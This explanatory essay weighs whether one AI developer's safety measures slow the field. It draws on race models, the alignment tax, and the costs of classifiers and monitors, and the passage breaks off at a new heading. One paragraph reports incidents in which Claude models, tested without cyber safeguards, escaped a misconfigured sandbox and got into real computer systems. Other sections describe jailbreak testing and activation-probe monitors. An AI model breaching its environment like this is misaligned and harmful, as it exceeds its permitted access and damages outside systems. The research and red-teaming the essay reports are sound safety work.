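# Do one developer's safety measures slow AI development? External safeguards compared with interpretability and alignment research

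## Two kinds of safety measure and four meanings of "slowing down"

An AI safety measure is anything a developer does to keep its systems from causing harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems act in ways nobody intended. Some measures bind a whole industry, for example when a law requires them. Others are unilateral, meaning one developer adopts them while its rivals remain free not to. The usual complaint about unilateral measures is that the careful company spends time and money on them while everyone else continues at full speed. Whether that is true depends on the measure and on what "slow" means, and people who argue about it often have different measures and meanings in mind.

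The argument mostly concerns companies at the frontier, the few whose models are the most capable at a given time. Many of the examples come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, because both announced safety measures during 2026 that had visible downsides for them.

### How developers make a frontier model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model is a network with very many adjustable values, called weights, and it learns by predicting the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use, because it continues text whether or not that helps the user.

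The next stages turn it into a product. Jan Leike, who worked on OpenAI's early assistant model InstructGPT, lists the steps in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. People collect prompts and write good answers, and the model trains on them. People then compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences. In the last step, called reinforcement learning, the main model trains to get high scores from the second model. The whole sequence took about nine months for GPT-3, but by the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could do it in three by reusing data and code. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to make models better at programming and mathematics, so the same stage serves both safety and capability.

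Testing follows, by the company's own staff and sometimes by outsiders, and then release, which may begin with a few selected partners.

Developers do safety work at every stage. During pretraining, a developer can leave dangerous material out of the training text and guard the weights against theft. Most alignment training, which aims to make the model behave as its developers intend, happens during reinforcement learning. In testing, staff try to provoke dangerous behavior and may examine the model's internal computations. After release, filters and monitors check the model's inputs and outputs.

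The stages also feed back into each other. Companies use new models internally, including to build the next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), names this as the main reason AI had advanced "drastically faster" since roughly that summer. If he is right, a rule about how a company uses its own models can slow its research in a way that a filter on the public product can't.

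### Outside the model and inside it

An external safeguard is a protection around a model or its developer, such as a legal duty, an outside test, a filter or a monitor. One example is the misuse classifier, a separate model or part of a model that detects and blocks dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic uses classifiers to block requests for help with biological weapons, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describe an automated system it built to search for ways around them. Another is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who has roughly the same access as an employee and checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments.

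In internal safety work, researchers try to understand or change the model itself. The clearest example is alignment training. The other main branch is interpretability, in which researchers study a model's internal computations to find out how it produces its outputs.

Amodei makes nearly the same distinction in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that the danger of misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how it tests them, and that the danger of losing control of a model depends on careful training, how well its makers can see inside it, and their willingness to hold it back "when something looks wrong." But holding a model back is a decision about timing, and either kind of safety work can lead to it.

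A rough way to tell the two kinds apart is to ask whether removing the measure would change the model itself. For some cybersecurity tests, Anthropic deliberately ran Claude models without their cyber safeguards. In three incidents it reported in July 2026, the models reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment and got into real computer systems. Without the safeguards, only the models' training was left to prevent this, and it wasn't good enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' own motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

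Activation probes belong to both kinds of safety measure. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations, written here as *h*. Researchers collect activations from dangerous texts, such as questions about growing a pathogen, and from harmless ones, such as ordinary biology homework. They then fit coefficients *w* and an offset *b* so that the score *w·h + b* is high for the dangerous texts and low for the harmless ones. The system can then compute the score as the model runs and raise a flag when it passes a threshold.

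The technique comes from interpretability, since it depends on knowing that a model's internal signals carry readable information. Once deployed, the probe monitors the model without changing it, and it can need little extra compute because the model computes *h* anyway. If a company counts the research as interpretability and the finished probe as a safeguard, its safeguards will appear to need few resources and its interpretability team will appear unproductive.

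### What "slower" can mean

The word can describe the model. A safeguard may leave it giving worse answers, refusing more requests or costing more to run.

"Slowing down" can also mean releasing a model later. On November 30, 2026, CNN reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Such a pause delays customers' access but may not delay research, since a company that withholds a finished model can still use it in-house and train the next one.

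"Slowing down" can also mean slower research at one company. In the same week, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. It also adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period for research that expands AI capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026). It is hard to tell from the dates how much this slows the company down. The postponement applies to one model's pretraining, not to the rest of the company's research and development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). Researchers who spend the six weeks improving their methods may also recover some of the time once the run starts.

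Last, "slower" can refer to the frontier of the whole field, meaning the date by which *anyone* has built a model of a given ability. This is what people usually care about when they ask whether safety slows AI. Suppose the leading company would reach some level of ability in March and its nearest rival in April. If the leader delays by three months and the rival's plans don't change, the field gets there one month late. A longer delay by the leader would have no further effect, because the rival would still get there in April. A delay at a company that was never going to be first doesn't change the frontier date.

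In practice, rivals may well change their plans, in either direction. In the second essay, Amodei writes that a leading company has more power to pull others toward good safety practice, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He argues that Anthropic's strategy draws other companies into racing toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety, and that this is a poor trade if the safety on offer is inadequate. On that view, a careful company's effect on the speed of the field includes the effect of its having joined the race, which can't be measured by counting weeks of delay.

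Safety restrictions can make one developer's model less useful without slowing the field, as happened with image generators. OpenAI launched DALL·E 2 with conservative restrictions that made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and attracted more users. Leike, who gives this example, warns that the products also differed in other ways, so the restrictions may not explain the difference in users. But OpenAI's product did less than it could have, and users who wanted more could choose a competing product.

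### The currencies of safety

Some safety measures require extra computation every time a model runs. A monitor that reads everything the model writes, for example, needs its own processors. *Will Anthropic slow down?* (Heath, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure for its expanded monitoring in August 2026, which added roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it covered. The monitoring covered only part of the company's internal use, so the overall increase was smaller. Filters also refuse some requests from people who meant no harm, which is a drawback even when the filters need almost no computation.

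Outsiders notice lost calendar time first. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that six weeks is "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Researchers are scarcer than money at these companies, so it matters which ones move. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that, along with the delay, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to safety projects. These are the people who make the next model more capable. Earlier in the year, the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that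 product teams stopped developing new features in the meantime. The earlier transfer left customers without some features, but it probably affected the frontier much less than its headcount suggests.

Alignment runs and large interpretability experiments also occupy chips that could have trained something else. Some safety measures require developers to give up methods, a loss that seldom appears in any budget. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Engineers who used to fetch what they needed from the open internet now have to work some other way.

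The cost of running a monitor rises with use. The work of developing an alignment method, in Leike's experience, is mostly independent of the model's size, so a company pays for it once and spreads the cost over everything it builds later. He roughly guesses that InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 percent of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Even a large percentage surcharge can add little to the total if it applies to a small expense. Leike calculates that if alignment work done by AI systems would cost 1 percent of a new model's development, a 1,000 percent surcharge on that work would bring it to 11 percent of the model's development cost.

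### The alignment tax

The standard name for all this is the alignment tax, or safety tax. It covers whatever extra money, developer time or computing power an aligned system requires compared with an unaligned one, and any loss of performance.

An early version of the idea counted only time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, argued in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017) that aligning an advanced AI means extra code, extra testing and doing without some of the fastest methods. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human-level ability or better.) The full text, on the Alignment Forum, compares two imaginary projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One cuts every corner, while the other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25 percent. Yudkowsky claims that the careful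 project would take at least 50 percent longer or two years longer, whichever is less. For example, if the reckless project took two years, the careful one would take at least three, and if the reckless project took ten years, the careful one would take at least twelve.

Yudkowsky supports these figures by analogy with other engineering. NASA has written almost bug-free software, which he says cost a hundred times the usual amount per line. A space probe that nobody can repair after launch needs far more checking than a machine that can be repaired. He also lists burdens that an AI project in particular would probably face. For example, humans would have to approve major steps, which limits the speed of all the work that depends on them, and the project would have to do without rented cloud computers because it couldn't trust the provider with its code.

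This claim is hard to dispute for a single project. It applies less well to competition between real companies, because the comparison is with a rival that cuts *all* possible corners. Real rivals do a fair amount of alignment training, if only because customers dislike models that ignore instructions. The gap between a careful company and a somewhat less careful one should therefore be smaller than the gap Yudkowsky describes.

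The word "tax" came from alignment researcher Paul Christiano's talk *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), which credits the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano separates an AI's competence from whether it is trying to do what people want. Where the two conflict, the tax is the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment," as quoted in Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax*. Read strictly, this definition covers internal safety work but excludes much external safety work. A misuse classifier, for example, doesn't make a model try harder to do what its user wants and often stops it from doing so. Later writers have extended the term to filters and monitors.

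LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes two limiting cases. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of the system's performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI at all. According to the entry, the actual tax probably lies between the two. The entry also describes zero tax as the best case, but *The case for a negative alignment tax* (September 2024) argues that the tax falls below zero if alignment makes a system more useful. Leike had already noted that alignment training sometimes raises a model's scores.

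Christiano also distinguished paying the tax from reducing it. In the EA Forum's summary, getting the tax paid takes persuading individual companies or arranging for a group of them to pay together. Reducing it means favoring kinds of AI that are easier to align or finding ways to align the kinds that already exist. Rohin Shah, commenting on Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019), counted much policy work as improving the ability to pay.

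The distinction between paying the tax and lowering it fits the two kinds of safety measure fairly well. A company that uses a classifier or an outside audit is mostly paying the tax, and a law that binds everyone makes its rivals pay it too. Interpretability and alignment research take resources now in the hope of lowering the tax later. If the company publishes its findings, the tax also falls for its competitors, who contributed nothing to the research.

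This leads to three views of how one developer's safety measures affect AI development. The first is that safety work takes people, chips and time away from progress, so a company that does more of it advances more slowly. The second is that safety work helps progress, because developers who understand and can steer their models build better ones. The third is that one company's caution changes who leads but has little effect on the speed of the field.

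## Theories of what happens when one developer is careful alone

Researchers have written mathematical models of AI races since at least 2013. These models can't predict how much a particular company will lose by its next pause, but they state assumptions that verbal arguments often leave out. Their results depend mostly on two assumptions. The first is that safety and speed are substitutes, so a company gets more of one only by giving up some of the other. The second is whether rivals carry on as before when a competitor slows down or change their own plans.

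### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest *c − s* builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Once a team has won, only its own precautions affect the chance of disaster, because no other team finishes.

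A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI first, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 1.3, team B has 1.0, both have an enmity of 0.6, and everyone knows all of this. If both take complete precautions, A scores 0.3 and B scores 0, so A wins safely and B gets a payoff of 0.4. But B can do better by cutting its safety level to just under 0.7. This raises its score to just over 0.3, so it wins, with an expected payoff of about 0.7. A then loses because it took complete precautions, and the risk of disaster is about 30 percent.

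A can respond by cutting its own safety level to 0.5, which raises its score to 0.8. To beat that, B would have to go below 0.2, and its expected payoff would then be less than 0.2. Letting A win is worth 0.2 to B (a 50 percent chance of a safe AI, times 0.4), so B gives up. In general, the leader's safety level settles at its lead divided by the enmity, which here is 0.3 / 0.6, or 0.5. The leader can take complete precautions and still win only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

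In this example, A loses the lead by being careful, but the world is safer. The risk of disaster is 30 percent when A stays careful and loses, and 50 percent when A cuts corners to stay in front. A still does better for itself by cutting corners, with an expected payoff of 0.5 instead of 0.28. If B, the team behind, were the one to insist on complete precautions, A could take them too and still win, with no risk of disaster.

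Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge of teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with maximum enmity, whose capabilities could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The risk is 67 percent if both teams know both capabilities, because a team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut precautions. With three teams, the two figures are 67 and 75 percent.

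Each team in this model chooses only once, so it cannot slow down, watch what its rival does and then decide whether to continue, as a real company would.

### A leader that stops and waits

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk can grow as the firm moves further above the threshold. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate *α* and falls with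 its rival's capability at a smaller rate *β*.

The economists compare racing with pacing. In racing, both firms go at full speed forever. In pacing, the firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader advances to a chosen distance above the threshold and then stops until either safety or its rival catches up. Once both firms are level at the threshold, they advance together at speed *g*. The careful leader therefore gives up its lead and needs something in return.

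Whether a firm gains by slowing down alone depends on how the danger compares with two cutoffs. A firm that races instead of pacing gains extra speed of 1 − *g*. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the lower cutoff, because each firm's progress partly cancels the other's. If the rival will race regardless, a firm that slows down gives up (1 − *g*)*α*, the upper cutoff. When the danger is below the lower cutoff, the firms can't sustain permanent pacing, because either gains by breaking away. When it is above the upper cutoff, they can't sustain permanent racing, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between the cutoffs, either pattern can last, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects of the other.

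In one of their numerical examples in this middle range, a leader exactly at the threshold is slightly ahead of its rival. If it races, its discounted future profits are 0.3448 relative to its starting rate of profit. If it slows down and the rival keeps racing, it gets 0.3396. If the rival slows down too, the same formulas give about 0.37. The possible loss is much smaller than the possible gain, so a leader that saw a one-in-five chance of the rival joining would do better to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh chose the numbers for illustration, but the example shows why it matters so much whether a company assumes its rivals are certain to race.

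Greater danger, more patient firms and faster safety progress all favor pacing. Faster safety progress makes racing less dangerous, but it also reduces how much further a firm advances by racing instead of keeping to the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect is at least as strong as the first.

Even so, racing can persist when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. If the danger rises in proportion to a firm's distance above the threshold, racing firms move above a fast-rising threshold very slowly. Racing then adds little danger as well as little profit, so each firm can still find it worthwhile because the other is racing. If the danger instead jumps to a fixed level as soon as a firm crosses the threshold, fast enough safety progress does end the race.

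A leader may also start so far above the threshold that waiting doesn't make sense. Its existing AI models stay dangerous during a pause, so if safety needs years to catch up, the firm gives up years of growth while still exposed to disaster. In the theoretical model, a firm in this position races forever. A company that wants to use its lead for caution therefore has to do so before its AI has advanced far beyond what it knows how to make safe.

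Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose firms see each other's progress only when models come out, six months after development. If safety advances at half the maximum speed of development, a firm that secretly races during those six months gains the equivalent of three months' full-speed work before its rival notices. If the delay is long enough, a firm gains by secretly racing unless the danger is very high. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example through embedded evaluators. This is nearly the opposite of the 2013 result, in which knowing that a rival is close only gives a team a reason to cut precautions, because nobody can react later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that knows its rival has started racing can respond by racing too, and that prospect helps deter both.

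### How much of the pressure comes from rivalry

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) divides the pressure to race into parts and quantifies each. Gan models three companies during a "takeoff period," which runs from the first AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power goes to capability research. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and the rest is used to serve customers.

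When the companies race, each puts 50 percent into research, takeoff lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Gan takes the last two figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the companies instead each put in the same share, chosen to be best for them jointly, takeoff would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent. The extra time helps because safety knowledge accumulates and lowers the danger at every later stage.

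Gan then asks how much danger one more month of delay must remove before a company will accept it. He measures danger as accumulated hazard, in which 1 percent is roughly a 1 percent chance of catastrophe when the risk is small. For the three companies deciding together, 0.25 percent is enough, which is simply the cost of getting their money a month later. A company deciding alone in a race demands about 8.3 percent:

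| Source of the pressure | Percent a month |
|---|---|
| Impatience (discounting future income) | 0.25 |
| Bearing only part of the danger its own speed creates | 0.50 |
| Fear of losing commercial leadership | 7.5 |

Gan didn't measure the last item, the contest for leadership, though it looks decisive. He assumed that racing companies would choose 50 percent, then made the contest as strong as it had to be for that choice to make sense. In the resulting model, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. The calculation does show that, given the other assumptions, impatience and shared danger are far too weak to explain racing at that speed.

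The contest also matters less if AI is less dangerous. If the risk at full speed is 75 percent, removing the contest before the other force closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and coordination, and removing it afterward closes 39 percent, for an average of 65 percent. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, the average falls to 44 percent.

Gan also works out what happens when one of the three companies holds back alone. If it cuts its capability research share from 50 percent to 0.06 percent, the level that would be best if all three adopted it, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the reduction from a rule that bound all three. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, the rivals, now at the frontier, finish takeoff in about 20 months instead of 18.

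The rivals slow down because they are now more likely to win anyway, so they gain less from speed. When one of three companies shows a small amount of restraint, though, the others slow down only if the prize for leadership is more than three times the value each company keeps no matter who wins. If the prize is less than that, they speed up. With four companies, the prize has to be more than eight times that value. Gan's baseline is exactly at the threshold for three companies, where a small amount of restraint by one has no effect on the others. Whether rivals slow down or speed up therefore depends on a ratio that nobody has measured.

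In Gan's model, too, better safety research leads companies to develop faster, because it makes speed less dangerous. If safety research became 25 percent more productive, the chance of catastrophe at an unchanged speed would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the companies would raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent. Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful result because their firms, unlike Gan's, can avoid all danger by staying at the threshold, so faster safety progress raises the speed at which development is safe.

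### Whether a greater danger restrains anyone

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even a very large danger need not make every company careful. If a developer's rival will deploy anyway, and a disaster would ruin both of them, the developer faces the same possible loss whether it deploys now or waits, so only the prize for being first affects its decision. In Tan's model, making the catastrophe worse doesn't deter anyone and only widens the range of conditions in which developers deploy despite an expected loss.

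The cancellation depends on the rival creating the same danger whatever the first developer does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can change the danger, either directly, because the leader's own models create it, or by getting the rival to slow down too. So the disagreement is partly about facts. The size of a shared disaster gives a company a reason for caution only if the company can affect the chance of that disaster.

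People who think racing is inevitable usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates it with two countries. Each gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is better whatever the other country does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. The paper rejects this model, arguing that racing raises several catastrophic risks for the winner too, and that arriving first may not bring the dominance assumed in the winner's 4 points.

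Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, shows that a small change in assumptions can remove the dilemma. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your side builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if the other side does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the other side is going to rush, you have a strong reason to rush too. If it isn't, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which may well outweigh the benefit of a better position if humanity survives. This resembles a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together and each settles for a hare if he expects the other to leave.

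Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, makes the same point with a two-player game. A player who builds AI loses 1 unit, and the AI may destroy everything, in which case each player loses 10. If everyone survives and only one player has built, that player takes 10 from the other. With a 50 percent chance of doom, building alone has an expected payoff of −1, against 0 if nobody builds. But if the other player builds, building too gives −6 and holding back gives −10, so each player does best by doing whatever the other does. Whatever the other player does, building is better when the chance of doom is below 45 percent and worse when it is above 90 percent. Grace made the payoffs up, so the exact percentages aren't meaningful, but Fudenberg and Koh's much more elaborate model has the same pattern, with a middle range in which each player's best choice depends on what it expects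 the other to do.

The careful leader can fare worse when the players aren't equally placed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either race, with a 15 percent risk of losing control, or pause. In one of the four situations that result, each state acts sensibly by its own judgment: the front-runner pauses because it fears catastrophe and expects to stay ahead, while the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. People who warn against slowing down alone fear this situation.

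### The argument from reckless rivals

Grace reports the blogger Scott Alexander's warning that if people worried about safety criticize AI development, they will mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, and "the reckless ones will get there first." People inside the industry reason similarly. Fortune (2026) quoted an Anthropic researcher, speaking for himself, who said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

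Safety findings could also put a careful developer at a disadvantage. Suppose researchers discover that a cheap training method makes models deceptive. A careful company stops using it and falls a little behind, while a careless one keeps using it despite knowing the risk. Each new discovery of a danger then slows only the careful companies. On this view, interpretability research could harm the companies that do the most of it, because they would find the most reasons to stop using such methods.

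The argument is strongest when the rival doesn't respond to anything. If B in the two-team example takes no precautions whatever A does, B's score is 1.0. If A then takes complete precautions, it loses and disaster is certain. A can win only by cutting its own safety level below 0.3, so it should race, even though the risk of disaster is still just over 70 percent. If B is merely less careful than A and wants to survive, it cuts only as many precautions as it needs to win, and A can make the world safer by staying careful, as in the first example. The conclusion therefore depends on how reckless the rival is, not just on whether A is more careful.

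The argument about safety findings also leaves out findings that are methods rather than warnings. A company that cares only about sales will still adopt a method that makes its model follow instructions better. Customers, insurers, or a court that asks what a company knew can also push careless companies to act on a finding. The argument is strongest for findings that give a reason to stop but no alternative.

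Grace challenges the argument with a model in which each player divides its effort between safety and capability, and part of its safety work also helps its rival. In one example, unaligned AI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and a further 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts all its effort into capability and would handle success somewhat worse than the player. If the player shifts all its effort from capability to safety, its chance of arriving first falls from 50 percent to zero. This is still its best choice, because half of its safety work carries over to the rival. That brings the likely winner halfway to full safety, which is worth more than a chance of winning without much safety.

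This result depends heavily on the assumption that half of the safety work carries over to the other side. In an imagined conversation, Grace has a friend object that the other side may not use the research. Published alignment methods probably do carry over, at least when they take few resources to apply. An internal rule about when to pause carries over only if the rival copies it. The case for being careful alone is therefore stronger for research that anyone can use than for restraint.

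Grace argues more broadly that people overestimate the economic forces behind technology. Many valuable technologies have advanced slowly because of safety or ethical concerns. For example, countries have barely pursued human cloning, despite having no explicit agreement to avoid it. Progress can also stall when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mold on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. These cases show that technologies don't advance on their own at a fixed speed. But they are weaker evidence that a single careful company can slow a field, because the restraint Grace describes mostly came from stigma, professional norms or law that affected nearly everyone in the field.

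Carlsmith distinguishes two things a company can do by itself. It can "burn a lead," slowing down only until its competitors catch up, or it can drop out of the race and accept falling behind. A company may have to race to build a lead before it can burn one. Dropping out leaves the danger from other developers in place, although the company can then put more of its resources into safety research for others to use. Carlsmith thinks both options have a role but neither is likely to be enough.

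### The race to the top and its critics

Amodei replies that competition can improve safety as well as weaken it. In what he calls the "Race to the Top," other companies adopt a careful company's safety methods once it publishes them, and its detailed accounts of risk help the public oversee the industry. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, those companies become "much more interested" in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the press. He adds that the strategy doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

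In terms of the 2013 model, Amodei disputes the minus sign in *c − s*. If precautions bring in talent and sales, they can raise a company's score, and rivals will copy them for selfish reasons. This is plausible for some practices. For example, a company that keeps losing candidates because it has no outside evaluators can hire some, and may well do so for less than the lost candidates were worth. But outsiders have to be able to see the practice, and the company has to gain more from it than it loses. Training the next model two months later is visible, but a rival may gain more by using the two months than by copying the delay. The race to the top should therefore spread audits and published methods more easily than delays.

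Amodei's evidence for the hiring effect is his own experience with recruits, and Mowshowitz sees a possible flaw in it. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it values, so rivals may overestimate how much researchers care about those values. Mowshowitz still thinks the effects are usually good. He also notes Amodei's concession that the strategy works from second place, though less powerfully. If so, wanting to set an example doesn't by itself require a company to be in first place.

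Shaya Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, goes further, arguing that staying ahead for the sake of safety has made the race worse. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led an internal research infrastructure team, and left about three months before publishing the letter in late November 2026. Zarkesh believes Anthropic's people are sincere, and argues that if they think their company is more likely than others to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic first doubted whether to do capability research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing forward as desirable.

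The letter names several ways this speeds up the field. Anthropic advances the frontier and puts competitive pressure on OpenAI and Google. It also helps Chinese developers, who can train their own models on Claude's outputs (distillation). Zarkesh is more worried about distrust. Anthropic justifies its speed partly by saying it can't trust others to lead, so it has a reason to keep thinking badly of them, which makes cooperation harder.

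Both parts of this have a counterpart in the models. In Gan's calibration, two racing companies each put 11 percent of their computing power into research, and takeoff lasts about 28 months. With a third company, each puts in 50 percent and takeoff lasts 18 months. A well-intentioned newcomer would have the same effect as any other if it competed for the same prize. Gan's result weakens if each added company brings its own fixed amount of danger, since companies may then choose to do less research as their number grows. Distrust corresponds to enmity in the 2013 model. With an enmity of 0.3 instead of 0.6, team A in the example could take complete precautions and still win. The enmity that matters is the trailing team's, since that team decides whether to cut corners to overtake. So if Zarkesh is right about Anthropic's attitude, that attitude does the most damage when Anthropic is behind.

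The letter also assumes that OpenAI and Google would have moved more slowly without Anthropic, which nobody can verify. And Zarkesh gives Anthropic "a great deal of credit" for admitting embedded evaluators, delaying its next pretraining run and moving capability researchers to safety. Those decisions show that Anthropic doesn't always put staying ahead first.

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected the pressure of a race to make people cut corners in future. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China.

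Zarkesh cites a disclosure by OpenAI as an example of a better way to act alone. OpenAI published its models' perplexity losses without any assurance that anyone would reciprocate. These losses measure how well a model predicts text after pretraining, and frontier companies normally guard them closely. The disclosure didn't slow OpenAI down, but it gave rivals a better view of its internal progress. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need that kind of view before they can trust each other to pace themselves. Zarkesh also notes that OpenAI may expect a speed limit based on this measure to suit it better than it suits its competitors.

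### What the models can't show

None of the three main models can be used to test whether safety work slows a company down. Armstrong and colleagues assume that it does, by subtracting safety from capability. In Gan's model, companies can't choose how much safety research to do, and the chips they use for it can't be used for anything else. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safety threshold rises on its own without using any firm's resources, so a firm can't raise it by hiring more alignment researchers. None of the three allows for the possibility that understanding an AI model helps its developer build a better one.

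They also treat safety as a single quantity, although a filter, an interpretability team and a pause burden a company in quite different ways. A model that represents all three with one number can't be used to identify which of them a company could adopt alone without losing its position.

The players in the models also understand the danger and act on it. Carlsmith points out that a real competitor may not believe in the risk at all. Such a company would race whatever the others did, and wouldn't want an agreement to slow down even if everyone else had signed it. Other companies may want to slow down but believe they can't do it alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes this mood among AI executives and researchers. If many of them hold that belief, it helps keep the race going, whether or not it was true to begin with.

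Some safety researchers also dispute the theoretical models' account of where safety knowledge comes from. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, and mostly in Gan's, it grows with time, so waiting helps. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list a competing view among the arguments for racing. On that view, alignment research needs more capable AI systems, both to study and to use as research assistants, so slower AI development also slows alignment research. A delay would then help much less than it does in the theoretical models. Gan also calculates the extreme case, in which safety knowledge doesn't grow at all. Slowing down then only prolongs exposure to danger, and the companies have no reason to do it, alone or together.

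## What filtering and monitoring cost to run

Developers have better cost figures for filters and monitors than for any other safety measure, because they add a measurable amount of computation to every request. The published figures have fallen steeply since 2025. But they mostly describe the cost of serving customers, which can rise without slowing a company's research.

### A classifier between the user and the model

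A misuse classifier is often a language model itself, usually smaller than the one it guards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the system Anthropic built around Claude. One classifier reads the user's request. Another reads the answer as Claude writes it, and after each token (a word or part of a word) estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful. The system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold, so users can start reading before the check is complete.

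The researchers trained the classifiers using a "constitution," a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. In their chemical weapons example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but may not help anyone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without the usual safety training wrote sample requests and answers for both categories, and the researchers had them translated and rephrased for variety. They then trained Claude models to tell the two apart, adding harmless text from contractors to reduce false alarms. When a new danger appears, staff can change the list and generate new examples.

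The version of the classifiers that Anthropic considered practical added 23.7 percent to the computation needed to run the model, measured on 1,000 sampled exchanges. In a sample of 5,000 conversations from ordinary customer traffic, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The system refused over 95 percent of a test set of jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's safeguards) with the classifiers, compared with 14 percent without them.

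The human testing involved a different version. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and in more than 3,000 hours none of them got all ten test questions answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), acknowledges that the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power. The 23.7 percent figure is for the version that needed less computing power, which was evaluated with automated tests, and not for the prototype that people attacked.

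### How the cost fell

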